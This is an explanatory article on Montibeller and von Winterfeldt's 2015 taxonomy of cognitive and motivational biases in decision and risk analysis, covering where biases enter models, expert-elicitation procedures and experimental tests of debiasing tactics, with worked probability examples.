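# Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's taxonomy of biases in decision and risk analysis

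## The 2015 review and how it sorts biases

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, a 2015 review article by Gilberto Montibeller and Detlof von Winterfeldt in the journal *Risk Analysis*, catalogues the ways people's judgment goes wrong when they supply the numbers for a formal analysis, and matches each one with tactics for reducing it. Montibeller trained as an electrical engineer and taught at the London School of Economics and Loughborough University before becoming a professor of operations management at Bristol, according to *Gilberto Montibeller*, a profile from the logistics research centre MIT CTL. Von Winterfeldt co-founded CREATE, a centre at the University of Southern California that studies terrorism risk, and retired at the end of 2025 after more than 50 years at the university, according to CREATE's *Detlof von Winterfeldt Retires from USC*.

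Decision analysis breaks a hard choice into parts. An analyst lists the options, the uncertain events that could follow each one and the things the decisionmaker cares about, puts numbers on the probabilities and values, and calculates which option comes out best. Risk analysis similarly estimates the uncertainties themselves, such as the chance that a reactor's cooling system fails in a given year. Often there isn't enough data to supply the numbers, so the analyst uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments, usually probabilities, from people who know the subject.

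The 2015 review starts from the point that models in decision and risk analysis rely on inputs from people, whose judgment is fallible. If an engineer gives too narrow a range for the cost of a bridge, the calculation carries the error into the result and makes it look more credible. This weakens the argument, made by some analysts, that a model is more trustworthy than unaided judgment. They base that argument on the many errors in judgment that psychologists have documented since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work of the early 1970s.

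Lists of biases existed before 2015, including a 1999 one by von Winterfeldt. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt claim their review is new in four ways: they include motivational biases, take the viewpoint of an analyst who needs particular judgments for a particular model, separate biases that are hard to correct from those that are easy to correct, and draw on practitioners' tactics as well as experiments. Including motivational biases was only partly new, since they acknowledge that an earlier taxonomy covered group pressure. They narrow the scope by mostly considering one expert at a time, setting aside experts who don't try very hard, and assuming that careful selection will keep out people with blatant conflicts of interest.

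### Cognitive and motivational bias

In the review, a cognitive bias is a systematic gap between a person's answer and the "correct" answer given by a formal rule of probability or utility theory (the mathematics of consistent preferences). A motivational bias is a conscious or unconscious distortion of judgment caused by how desirable an event, consequence, outcome or choice is. Someone who thinks "a storm and a blackout" more probable than "a blackout" has made a cognitive error, because two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. A contractor who understates costs to win a bid has a motivational bias.

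A single estimate can satisfy both definitions, because one identifies an error by comparing the estimate with a rule, whatever the cause, and the other identifies it by its cause.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt give the example of software schedules. Estimates of how long a project will take are often too optimistic even when nobody is pressing for a short answer or gains by giving one. They count this as a motivational bias because motives need not be conscious. They may be right, but a programmer who pictures the work going smoothly, and forgets the week that will be lost to a broken server, would give the same short estimate without wishing for it. The review also lists a cognitive bias that covers this case, omission of important variables. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, the psychologists Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) mention findings that people are less prone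 to underestimate somebody else's completion time. This could reflect motive, but it could also arise because an outsider pictures the work differently.

Confirmation bias fits less well as a motivational bias. The review defines it as a desire to confirm one's belief that leads to unconscious selectivity in gathering and using evidence. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, trace the idea back to a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason, in which people tried to work out a rule for triplets of numbers by proposing their own. The rule was "increasing numbers". Many participants proposed triplets that fitted their current guess and seldom ones that would break it. They didn't need to *want* the guess to be true, and most eventually found the rule. The term "confirmation bias" was only later extended to many kinds of partisan reasoning. An expert may therefore search one-sidedly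 out of habit, with no motive for an analyst to find.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class overconfidence as a cognitive bias, though it could easily have a motive behind it, since giving a narrow range makes an expert look more knowledgeable. Their definition covers both ranges that are too narrow and estimates that exceed actual performance. Yet their research agenda gives engineers who overestimate a project's performance, and underestimate its cost and duration, as an example of subconscious motivational bias, so the same behaviour seems to fall into both categories.

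Part of the difficulty lies in the word. Hahn and Harris distinguish several uses of "bias". In everyday speech it means partiality. In the research tradition that Tversky and Kahneman began, it means systematic departure from a norm. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is its average value over many samples minus the true value, and a little of it can be worth having, because

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

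A method that is slightly off on average but varies less from sample to sample can give estimates closer to the truth than an unbiased one. In signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on noisy evidence, bias means a threshold that favours one response. A doctor who refers patients on faint signs of cancer is biased in this sense, and is right to be if a missed cancer does much more harm than a needless follow-up.

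This bears directly on one of the motivational entries, the "undesirability of a negative event", in which a wish to be prudent distorts estimates of harm. The authors' examples include risk assessments that deliberately use conservative figures at every step. Caution of that kind is sensible in the doctor's threshold. In a probability it does damage, because whoever uses the number next can't see the safety margin and may add another. (The authors are not consistent about the direction, either. At one point they describe the bias as giving undesirable events *lower* probabilities, but conservative assessments push them up.)

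Hahn and Harris think the evidence that people's wishes distort their probability estimates is weak. Well-controlled laboratory studies have generally not found the effect, and some have found the opposite, with people rating bad outcomes as more likely. Apparent cases outside the laboratory can often be explained by people reasoning fairly from one-sided facts. Hahn and Harris cite a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl, which they say found little evidence that desirability directly affects probability estimates. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite the same review in support of the bias, for its results on games of chance. Wishful thinking and one-sided facts may do the same damage to an analysis, but the remedies differ, because an expert with one-sided facts needs more facts.

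### Hard and easy to correct

The second division is between biases that are easy to correct and those that are hard. An analyst can remove an easy bias by explaining the logic or by decomposition, which means splitting a judgment into parts, getting each part separately and combining them by calculation. Hard biases tend to resist logic, decomposition, training and tools. All the motivational biases count as hard, so only the cognitive biases fall into both groups.

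This is based on a classification of errors by origin that the psychologist Hal Arkes published in 1991. Strategy-based errors come from using an inferior method, such as settling for the first acceptable option instead of comparing them all. Association-based errors come from automatic links in memory. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* gives the example of people who imagine an outcome and then judge it more likely because imagining it brought up related memories. Psychophysically based errors occur because people's sense of a quantity doesn't change evenly with the quantity itself. According to *An indirect debiasing method*, the typical cases are reference-point effects, where the same result feels different depending on whether it counts as a gain or a loss.

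Arkes's remedy for strategy-based errors was to raise the stakes or make people justify their choices. The psychologist Richard Larrick objected that this works only on people who already know the better strategy. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt answer that in a formal analysis, the analyst knows the strategy and builds it into the model. They therefore class strategy-based errors as easy to correct and the rest as hard. Aczel and colleagues caution that later research has complicated the scheme, because one bias can have several causes, and some biases that seemed to be a single effect, such as anchoring, have turned out to be several.

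The full list has 26 entries.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive, hard to correct (12)** | | |
| Anchoring | An estimate stays too close to a starting number | Psychophysical |
| Availability | Events that come easily to mind get too high a probability | Association |
| Certainty effect | People overvalue a sure thing against a comparable gamble | Psychophysical |
| Equalizing bias | People spread weights or probabilities too evenly | Psychophysical |
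| Gain-loss bias | Answers change when a gain reappears as a loss | Psychophysical |
| Myopic problem representation | People work from an oversimplified picture of the problem | Association |
| Omission of important variables | Something that matters never enters the analysis | Association |
| Overconfidence | Estimates exceed actual performance, or ranges are too narrow | Association |
| Proxy bias | A stand-in measure (tons of pollutant) outweighs the real goal (health) | Psychophysical |
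| Range insensitivity | An objective's weight ignores how far its outcomes can vary | Psychophysical |
| Scaling biases | The response scale pulls answers about, for example to its middle | Psychophysical |
| Splitting biases | Dividing or regrouping items changes their total weight or probability | Psychophysical |
| **Motivational, all hard (5)** | | |
| Affect influenced | Liking or dread colours the estimate | Association |
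| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | Association |
| Desirability of a positive event or consequence | Hoped-for outcomes look more likely | Association |
| Undesirability of a negative event or consequence | Caution about harm distorts the estimate | Association |
| Desirability of options or choice | Numbers drift towards a preferred option | Association |
| **Cognitive, easy to correct (9)** | | |
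| Ambiguity aversion | People avoid gambles with unknown odds | Strategy |
| Base-rate neglect | People ignore how common the event is | Strategy |
| Conjunction fallacy | Two events together seem likelier than one of them | Strategy |
| Conservatism | People revise too little on new evidence | Strategy |
| Endowment effect, status quo bias, sunk cost | Ownership or past spending sways a choice about the future | Strategy |
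| Gambler's fallacy, hot hand | People see patterns in independent events | Strategy |
| Insensitivity to sample size | Extreme results seem equally likely in small and large samples | Strategy |
| Nonregressive prediction | Predictions from a weak clue are too extreme | Strategy |
| Subadditivity, superadditivity | Probabilities of the parts don't sum to that of the whole | Strategy |

Two of the easy corrections are worth doing with numbers. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a chemical plant loses power next year at 5%, and the chance that it loses power *and* leaks gas at 6%. That is the conjunction fallacy. Every year with both events is also a year with a power cut, so the joint figure can't be the larger one. The analyst shows the engineer why, perhaps with overlapping circles, and then asks for the pieces separately: the chance of a power cut (A), and the chance of a leak (B)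 given a power cut. If the second answer is 20%, then

P(A and B) = P(B given A) × P(A) = 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,

or 1%. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that few people in experiments insist on the original answer once they have seen the logic.

For base-rate neglect, suppose 2% of a firm's pumps have a hidden crack. A test gives a warning for 80% of cracked pumps and for 10% of sound ones. The test gives a warning; how likely is a crack? Many people answer somewhere near 80%. The analyst asks for the base rate and the two warning rates separately and combines them by Bayes' rule:

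P(crack given warning) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14.

Out of 1,000 pumps, 16 cracked ones and 98 sound ones give warnings, so the chance that a pump with a warning is cracked is about 14%. Someone who ignores the base rate, and treats cracked and sound as equally likely beforehand, gets 89% for any batch. That is far too high here, but too low in a batch where 90% of pumps are cracked and the right answer is about 99%. Hahn and Harris use this reversal to argue that researchers should test a supposed bias over a wide range of values before naming it.

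### How well the division holds up

An easy correction can fix the model without changing how the person thinks. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on an old distinction between biases that lie in the person and biases that lie in the task, and they count training and knowledge as ways to modify the decision maker. Some of the easy corrections modify the decision maker in this sense. For the gambler's fallacy, the review's only remedy is to explain the probability logic and why the events are independent. Others change the task without the expert having to learn anything, as when the analyst asks for a base rate separately. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt concede that decisionmakers may still feel the "tug" of sunk costs after the analyst leaves past spending out of the calculation. A minister who has already spent a billion on a railway might still build it because of that spending, even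 after reading an analysis that ignores the billion.

The correction also requires an analyst to break the question into parts. An expert who answers a one-line question with a single probability gets no help with base rates, and the "easy" bias then does as much harm as a hard one. Decomposition guarantees a consistent answer, but the answer's accuracy depends on the component probabilities. If the engineer assumes that sound pumps give a warning 10% of the time but the true rate is 20%, the correct answer is under 8%, not 14%. Hahn and Harris report a related result about conjunctions. In computer simulations, averaging two rough probabilities, which is wrong in principle, can do about as well as multiplying them, because multiplication compounds the errors in both.

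Biases on the easy list can still be common and persistent. Aczel and colleagues tested 154 Hungarian students, gave about two-thirds of them three hours of training, and tested everyone again four weeks later. Before training, 64% of answers were right on anchoring, a hard bias, and only 16% on sample size, an easy one. Afterwards, the only improvement was on a combined score for four statistical errors, three of which are on the easy list. Sunk cost, also on the easy list, did not improve, and neither did anchoring or overconfidence. Most of the biases were tested with a single task, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the easy list mixes statistical mistakes, which teaching can reduce, with feelings about loss, which it may not. The endowment effect looks especially out of place on the easy list because it depends on losses weighing more than equal gains, which is very close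 to the gain-loss bias on the hard list.

The weakest part of the scheme is the claim that every motivational bias is hard to correct, because hardly anyone has tried to correct them. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call the testing of tactics against these biases "a virtually unexplored field", in which only scoring rules (formulas that reward honest probabilities) have been tested, with mixed results. For the desirability of options bias, they cite "only anecdotal evidence" that it occurs, such as skewed risk assessments at Defra, the British environment department.

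There is still decent reason to expect motivational biases to be hard to correct. Some biases are easy to correct because the person can see a contradiction and agrees to remove it. But an expert who says 30% and would have said 15% with nothing at stake has broken no rule of probability, so the analyst has no error to point to.

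## Where each bias enters an analysis

An expert's probability can be biased without breaking any rule, so an analyst has a better chance of catching the bias earlier, by knowing which questions tend to produce it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt map the biases onto eleven steps at which people supply judgments to a model. Three steps deal with uncertainty (what could happen and how likely it is), four with values (what matters and how much) and four with choices (which options to compare and what would follow from each). The map includes only the 17 biases they classify as hard to correct.

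| Step | Cognitive biases | Motivational biases |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty** | | |
| Define the quantity and the events behind it | Availability, omission, oversimplified problem, overconfidence | Confirmation |
| Give probabilities | Anchoring, availability, equalizing, overconfidence, scaling | Affect, desirability of events and options |
| Combine the experts | Anchoring, overconfidence | Desirability of events |
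| **Values** | | |
| List the objectives | Availability, omission, oversimplified problem | |
| Choose a measure for each objective | Gain-loss, proxy, scaling | |
| Score the levels of each measure | Anchoring, certainty effect, gain-loss | Affect, desirability of options |
| Weight the objectives | Equalizing, gain-loss, proxy, range insensitivity, splitting | Affect, desirability of options |
| **Choices** | | |
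| List the options | Anchoring, availability, omission, oversimplified problem | Affect, desirability of options |
| List the events that could follow | Availability, omission, oversimplified problem, overconfidence | Confirmation |
| Give probabilities | Anchoring, availability, equalizing, gain-loss, overconfidence, splitting | Affect, confirmation, desirability of events and options |
| Estimate the consequences | Anchoring, overconfidence, scaling, splitting | Affect, desirability of events and options |

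"Desirability of events" here covers both wishful and over-cautious estimates.

The table's gaps are less informative than its entries. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list confirmation, gain-loss and splitting biases only for decision trees (diagrams of options and the events that could follow them), and scaling bias only for risk models, although judging how likely an event is takes much the same thinking in both. An expert with confirmation bias, who favours evidence for one theory, will probably do so in either kind of model.

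### Uncertainty

Suppose a company wants to estimate the probability that its chemical plant will release toxic gas next year, and an analyst asks engineers to list the ways it could happen. Both experts and laypeople list too few. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, people think of the causes that already seem most probable to them, leave out others because of limited memory and time pressure, and then overestimate how complete their list is. Accurate estimates for the listed causes don't make up for the missing ones. If the engineers correctly give 1% to each of three causes but forget a fourth with a 2% chance, the model will show about 3% instead of about 5%.

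Vague definitions can also make experts seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. One engineer may take "release" to mean any leak, and another only a leak that reaches the town. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, describe a test of "clairvoyance", under which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking for more information. They also advise against asking about quantities that exist only in a model. Real rock has cracks of many sizes at uneven distances, so "the spacing of the fractures" has no true value for a geologist to estimate.

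More biases enter when the engineers estimate probabilities. Last year's figure or a small set of data can anchor their estimate. A recent explosion at another plant comes easily to mind and pushes the estimate up. Overconfident engineers leave out extreme cases, and hope can lower the estimate or caution raise it.

Scaling biases come from the form on which people answer. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list five. People overstate small quantities and understate large ones. They raise their answers by a whole digit at a time, as from 10 to 100, as if the scale were logarithmic. They use most of the scale even when the things they are judging vary little, they arrange their answers symmetrically around a midpoint, and they use every part of the scale equally often. For example, an engineer who is unsure how fast something leaks may lean towards 3 litres an hour on a form that offers 1, 2,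 3, 4 or 5, but towards 100 on one that offers 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

Equalizing is a pull towards an even spread across whatever branches the analyst has drawn. As an illustration with invented numbers, take an engineer who believes that a pump has a 10% chance of failing, but whose answer gives 30% weight to an even split among the *n* branches on the form:

stated probability = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × (1/*n*).

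In each case, the engineer believes the probability of failure is 10%, and the answer gives that belief a weight of 0.7 and an even split across the branches a weight of 0.3. With two branches, "fails" and "keeps running", the answer is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. If the analyst divides "keeps running" into full, reduced and minimal power, there are four branches, and the answer falls to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%. If the analyst instead leaves "keeps running" whole and divides failure into three causes, failure has three of the four branches, and its total rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 75% = 29.5%.

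In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) explain their results in a similar way. They propose that people start from equal probabilities for all the listed events and then adjust too little. In five studies, they found the effect both for separate events and for continuous quantities. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. The 30% weight does not come from Fox and Clemen. The weighted average is a convenient way to express the idea, and *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar form, a linear combination of the support for an event and a prior belief. However, a fixed weight can't be right for very rare events. An engineer who believed the probability of a pump failure was 1 in 1,000 would have to answer 15% on a two-branch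 form, which nobody who knew pumps would do.

Fox and Clemen connect their finding to older experiments on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When experimenters removed branches from a tree, the probabilities people gave the remaining branches changed in ways they shouldn't have. Researchers had suggested that named causes come to mind more easily, that the categories were ambiguous, or that participants took the list as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. Fox and Clemen conclude that these explanations can't fully account for the effect.

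Later work supports a bias towards the even split but suggests that it is weaker than it first appeared. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a mostly successful replication of experiments from 2003, but with smaller effects and no consistent support for one question and one whole study. Asking for a range doesn't avoid the bias. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the number of branches also affected people who gave a lower and an upper probability.

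### Combining experts

If several engineers have answered, the analyst can average their probabilities or ask them to agree on one. An average removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If ten engineers fill in the same two-branch form and all give probabilities too close to 50%, the average will also be too close to 50%.

Discussion carries risks of its own. The first number that somebody says aloud can anchor everyone else. Groups also polarize, which means that discussion pushes members further in the direction they already leaned, so a mildly hopeful group can end up very hopeful. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt mention these effects in 2015, and later they extended their list to groups. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, gives the five group biases that they added:

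- False consensus: members overestimate how far the others agree with them, so they never discuss some wrong assumptions.
- Groupthink: a close-knit group wants agreement and stops looking for other options or more information.
- Polarization.
- Escalation of commitment: a group keeps backing a plan that is clearly failing.
- Group overconfidence, beyond that of the individual members.

The group biases overlap a good deal, since groupthink and polarization both make escalation worse. Escalation also looks like a group version of sunk cost, one of the biases that are easy to correct, but a group united behind a failing project may not let the analyst leave past spending out of the model.

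Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's example of a good group procedure comes from a study of severe accident risks at five US nuclear plants, known as NUREG-1150. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*, recount that the first attempt relied mostly on in-house experts and project staff, and that peer reviewers strongly criticized it. For the second, the team recruited about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, trained them in judging probabilities and helped them break questions into parts. The procedure ran as follows:

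1. The experts meet and exchange views and concerns about a particular risk.
2. They study it separately. Winkler and colleagues put this period at about eight weeks.
3. They meet again and explain how they approached the problem, without giving their probabilities.
4. At the same meeting, an analyst elicits a probability distribution from each expert individually.
5. The analysts display the results, the experts discuss their disagreements, and anyone who needs to can give a new distribution.
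6. The analysts average the distributions. Nobody has to agree.

The team also had to decide what to do with people who knew a lot but had a stake in the answer. One was an employee of a pump manufacturer, who had information the panel lacked about how a pump would perform under severe stress. The employee testified to the panel but didn't join it.

Holding back the numbers until step 4 protects only the first answers from shared anchors, because everyone has seen the group's results by the time they revise.

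Averaging without forced consensus keeps the disagreement visible. Suppose one expert expects a containment wall to fail at a pressure of about 50 units and another at about 100, each with a standard deviation of 5. For the equal-weight average of the two distributions,

variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means = 25 + 625 = 650,

so the standard deviation is about 25, five times what either expert gave. If both experts were overconfident, the wider spread makes up for some of it. But the mean is 75, a pressure at which neither expert thinks the wall is at all likely to fail. A regulator who uses only the mean is relying on a number that nobody believes. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt acknowledge the cost: the result is not a group consensus, which some decisions need. Winkler and colleagues see drawbacks on the other side as well, since a group that must agree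 can fall under the sway of a few dominant members, or fail to agree at all.

The procedure produced around 1,000 distributions, and peer reviewers received it much better than the first attempt. Their response is evidence that the procedure was credible, but not that the probabilities were accurate, which is very hard to check for severe reactor accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* still sets the goal of representing the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views.

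### Values

To compare options on several objectives, an analyst typically scores each option on each objective, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. People have trouble with the first step, listing the objectives. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, report an experiment in which people could name only about half of the objectives that they recognized as relevant when they saw a list.

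Because of the gain-loss bias, scores can depend on where people start. Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman offered a choice between two jobs, one with a 20-minute commute and limited social contact, the other with a 60-minute commute and more contact. Of the people told that their current job was isolated but 10 minutes away, 70% chose the shorter commute, compared with 33% of those told that their current job was very sociable but 80 minutes away. Both groups were offered the same two jobs, but people gave more weight to whatever they would lose.

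Range insensitivity affects the weights. A weight should reflect how much the options differ on an objective, not just how much the person cares about it in general. Suppose someone is choosing between flats whose rents differ by up to £200 a month and whose commutes differ by up to 20 minutes, and thinks these two differences matter equally. Each gets a weight of 0.5, which makes a minute worth £10 a month. Then a new flat widens the range of rents to £400. If value changes evenly with money, the rent difference now matters twice as much as the commute difference, so the weights should be 2/3 and 1/3. Someone who keeps both weights at 0.5 unknowingly doubles the value of a minute to £20 a month. The analysis will then favour a flat that costs £150 a month more and has a commute 10 minutes shorter, although this person thinks the shorter commute is worth only £100.

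Experiments show that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. Morton and Fasolo report that the problem is worst when the analyst asks only how important each objective is, a question they consider meaningless and refuse to answer themselves. In London, for example, nearly every flat is cramped, so space should get a small weight even from someone who cares about it a lot.

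Proxy bias means giving too much weight to a stand-in measure. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, cite an experiment on pollution control in which people gave the level of emissions more weight than was justified by the weight they gave the illness that emissions cause. People have to work out for themselves how emissions lead to illness, and they may not know enough to do it.

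Splitting bias means that an objective gains weight when the analyst divides it. If "character" becomes "attractive neighbourhood" and "attractive building", the two together tend to get more weight than "character" did. This may not be a separate bias from equalizing. People who spread weight evenly over the listed objectives will give more to one that is listed as two parts, which is how Morton and Fasolo explain splitting. Marttunen and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people fail to adjust for the smaller range of each part.

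All the splitting experiments that Marttunen and colleagues found reported a difference between split and unsplit weights. However, most research on such biases has used students making hypothetical decisions, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen criticized the experimental settings of the splitting studies. Marttunen and colleagues therefore examined 61 real environmental and energy cases. They found that the structure of the list of objectives can substantially affect the weights, especially when people weight the main headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its parts. For example, if cost and environment each get 0.5, and cost has one part while environment has five, the cost item keeps 0.5 and the environmental items average 0.1 each. Comparing cases can't fully separate this effect from real differences in what people cared about, but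 the results are consistent with the experiments.

They found no evidence of equalizing in the weights. This is a problem for the taxonomy's entry on equalizing, because the evidence for that bias came mainly from probabilities and from dividing up money. The older results are also easy to misread, because weights averaged over a large group tend towards 1/*n* even when each person's weights are uneven. If one person gives cost and safety 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each. Their finding doesn't rule out a weaker pull towards equal weights. With the 30% from the pump example, someone whose true weights were 0.8 and 0.2 would state 0.71 and 0.29. Those are still far from equal, and in a real case nobody knows the true weights, so the pull could go unnoticed.

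Montibeller accepts the result but reports having seen equalizing in his consulting work, on a tool for ranking animal health threats at Defra. Officials gave clearly different weights to four kinds of impact, with public health highest, but they (or their superiors) set all four at 25% in the final version because different weights would have been politically difficult to justify. The officials had no trouble telling the impacts apart, so this isn't the cognitive bias in the taxonomy.

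### Choices

An analysis can recommend only the options on its list. Organizations often compare a single proposal with carrying on as before, and people who look for more options tend to stay close to their first few ideas. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt add that someone who likes one option may leave out its rivals. Suppose a council leader wants a new bridge and asks for a comparison of the bridge with doing nothing. The list leaves out a ferry that would meet most of the need for a tenth of the cost, so the bridge can win even if every later estimate is unbiased. A missing option is harder to catch than a skewed probability because a second expert has no estimate of it to question. The leader may also just not have thought of a ferry, in which case the omission wasn't motivated, but the list would look the same.

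The same preference can shape the objectives. In his 2018 tutorial, Montibeller warns that people may include an objective because it favours a "pet" option, as the council leader might include "civic pride". The 2015 map probably should list a motivational bias at the step where objectives are set, but it doesn't.

Once the options are listed, the analyst asks about events and probabilities much as in a risk model. How the tree divides the outcomes can also change which option people prefer. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite work by Michael Birnbaum in which splitting a good outcome into two branches made a gamble more attractive, and splitting a bad one made it less attractive.

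### Treating the steps together

So far this section has matched each bias to a single step, but the final result is what matters to the decisionmaker. Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin argue in *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis* that biases from different steps can build up or cancel out, so analysts should judge a correction by its effect on the whole process.

Suppose a gas release has a true probability of 10% and a true cost of £50 million, so the expected loss is £5 million. If equalizing bias raises the estimated probability to 22% and wishful thinking halves the estimated cost to £25 million, the calculated expected loss is £5.5 million, close to the true figure. Correcting only the probability would reduce it to £2.5 million, half the true figure.

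Lahtinen and colleagues tested their idea by simulating a method called Even Swaps. A person using it trades one attribute against another, for example by naming the rent increase that would cancel out a shorter commute, until the options differ on only one attribute. The simulated people gave 10% to 50% too much weight to the attribute used to measure each trade (rent in this example) and up to 40% too much to losses. The standard procedure picked the same option as a bias-free process 86% of the time, and four modified procedures did so 92% to 98% of the time. The best one measured every trade against an extra attribute on which all the options were equal, used an imaginary middling option as the reference point, and restarted partway through with fewer options. It needed about twice as many trades. The modifications did not make the simulated people less biased, but arranged the trades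 so that their errors distorted the comparison less.

The researchers knew the biases and their sizes because they chose them for the simulation, but analysts seldom have that advantage. In the gas example, an analyst who corrected neither error would have got a good answer by luck. A colleague who reused the 22% in another model would carry over its error without the second error that had offset it.

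## How well the debiasing tactics work

The 2015 review lists tactics against every bias, but most come from practitioners' habits, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt admit that experimenters had tested only a few. They made testing a priority and then ran their own experiments on overprecision, the form of overconfidence in which the ranges people estimate are too narrow.

Overprecision is easier to measure than most biases. An experimenter asks for ranges on questions with known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and counts how often the true value falls outside the range. If people are 90% sure of each range, this should happen about 10% of the time. *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016) reports that 90% ranges generally contain the truth less than half the time. But the problem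 depends on the confidence level. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide.

One expert's overprecision is much harder to measure. If a perfectly calibrated person gives nine 90% ranges, there is a 39% chance that every range contains the true value (0.9⁹) and a 23% chance that two or more miss it. An analyst therefore can't use a short quiz to identify which experts need correcting.

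### Changing the question

Analysts usually elicit ranges by the fixed probability method. They give the expert a probability and ask for the matching value, as in "What cost does the bridge have only a 5% chance of exceeding?" With the fixed value method, they give the value and ask for the probability, as in "How likely is the bridge to cost more than £50 million?" Experts who choose the values themselves tend to start from a best guess and stay too close to it. With the fixed value method, the analyst can choose values that the expert wouldn't have considered.

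Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1978) and Abbas and colleagues (2008) compared two ways of eliciting a probability distribution. One asks people for the probabilities of fixed values, and the other asks for the values at fixed probabilities. Both studies found less overconfidence with fixed values. In the 2008 experiment the advantage was slight but consistent, and most participants preferred the fixed-value method.

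Asking for each end of the range separately also helps. Ferretti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Soll and Klayman compared asking for an 80% range with asking for two numbers, one with a 90% chance of being too low and one with a 90% chance of being too high. Both methods should produce the same range, but the ranges from separate questions contained the truth 57% of the time, compared with 39% for ranges given as a single answer.

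The order of the questions seems to matter less. The 2015 review advises analysts to start with the extremes, so that a best guess doesn't become an anchor. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 550 people, who estimated percentages such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Some gave their best estimate before their range and others after. The order made no difference to the calibration of the ranges. Best estimates were slightly more accurate when they came last, with an average error of about 20 percentage points instead of 22. Only one of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, but all nine favored giving the best estimate last, so doing so may make it slightly more accurate.

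A more ambitious change is to ask for a whole belief distribution. The analyst divides the scale into intervals, and the expert gives each one a probability so that they total 100%. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) reported that 90% ranges calculated from such answers were wider than ranges people gave directly, and contained the truth more often. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form itself might be producing this result. People may feel obliged to give some probability to every interval on the form, even those they consider impossible. If someone gives 2% to each of five such intervals, 10% of the probability goes to outcomes they don't believe can happen. With ten such intervals it would be 20%, so the width of the range would depend partly on how the analyst divided the scale.

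To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one of their ten studies, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in a belief distribution, some gave a 90% range and some did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence, estimated the chance that their prediction was within 5 points of the result, and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and 40 cents if the prediction was that close. Across the ten studies, belief distributions sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident, although the researchers had expected them to lower confidence. Assigning the probabilities apparently reinforced what people already thought.

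This doesn't directly contradict the 2010 result, since Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a best guess and Haran and colleagues measured ranges. A form could widen an expert's range while making the expert surer of the best guess. An analyst who only needs a distribution for a model might accept that, but the wider range wouldn't necessarily mean that the expert has become more open-minded.

### Challenging the answer

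Analysts also question experts after they give a range. They use a counterfactual prompt, which asks the expert to explain how the true value could lie outside the range. A 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave this some support, as people who listed arguments against their answers became less overconfident. Analysts also use hypothetical bets to check whether the expert would act on the stated probability.

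Ferretti and a team that included Montibeller and von Winterfeldt tested these tactics on 110 students at the Polytechnic University of Turin. Each student answered ten questions, half on the environment and half on general knowledge. They randomly assigned students to the fixed probability or the fixed value method, and to counterfactual prompts or bets. After dropping one question and 166 unusable answers, they had 824 pairs of distributions, each with one from before the prompts or bets and one from after.

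All the students first gave a lowest and a highest value that they were "absolutely sure" the truth would not go beyond. Those in the counterfactual groups then said whether they could think of an explanation for a value outside those limits, and if they could, the researchers asked them to widen the range. Those in the betting groups considered paying €100 if the truth was below their lowest value and receiving €1 if it wasn't, and then a similar bet on their highest value. If *p* is the probability of losing, the bet has a positive expected value when

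(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 > 0, or *p* < 1/101,

which is just under 1%. Someone who is absolutely sure should accept, and someone who refuses should widen the range. But a person who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would refuse at any probability above 1/201, or about 0.5%. And because the money is imaginary, an overconfident student can accept at no cost. If the truth were really below the lowest value one time in ten, accepting would lose about €9 on average.

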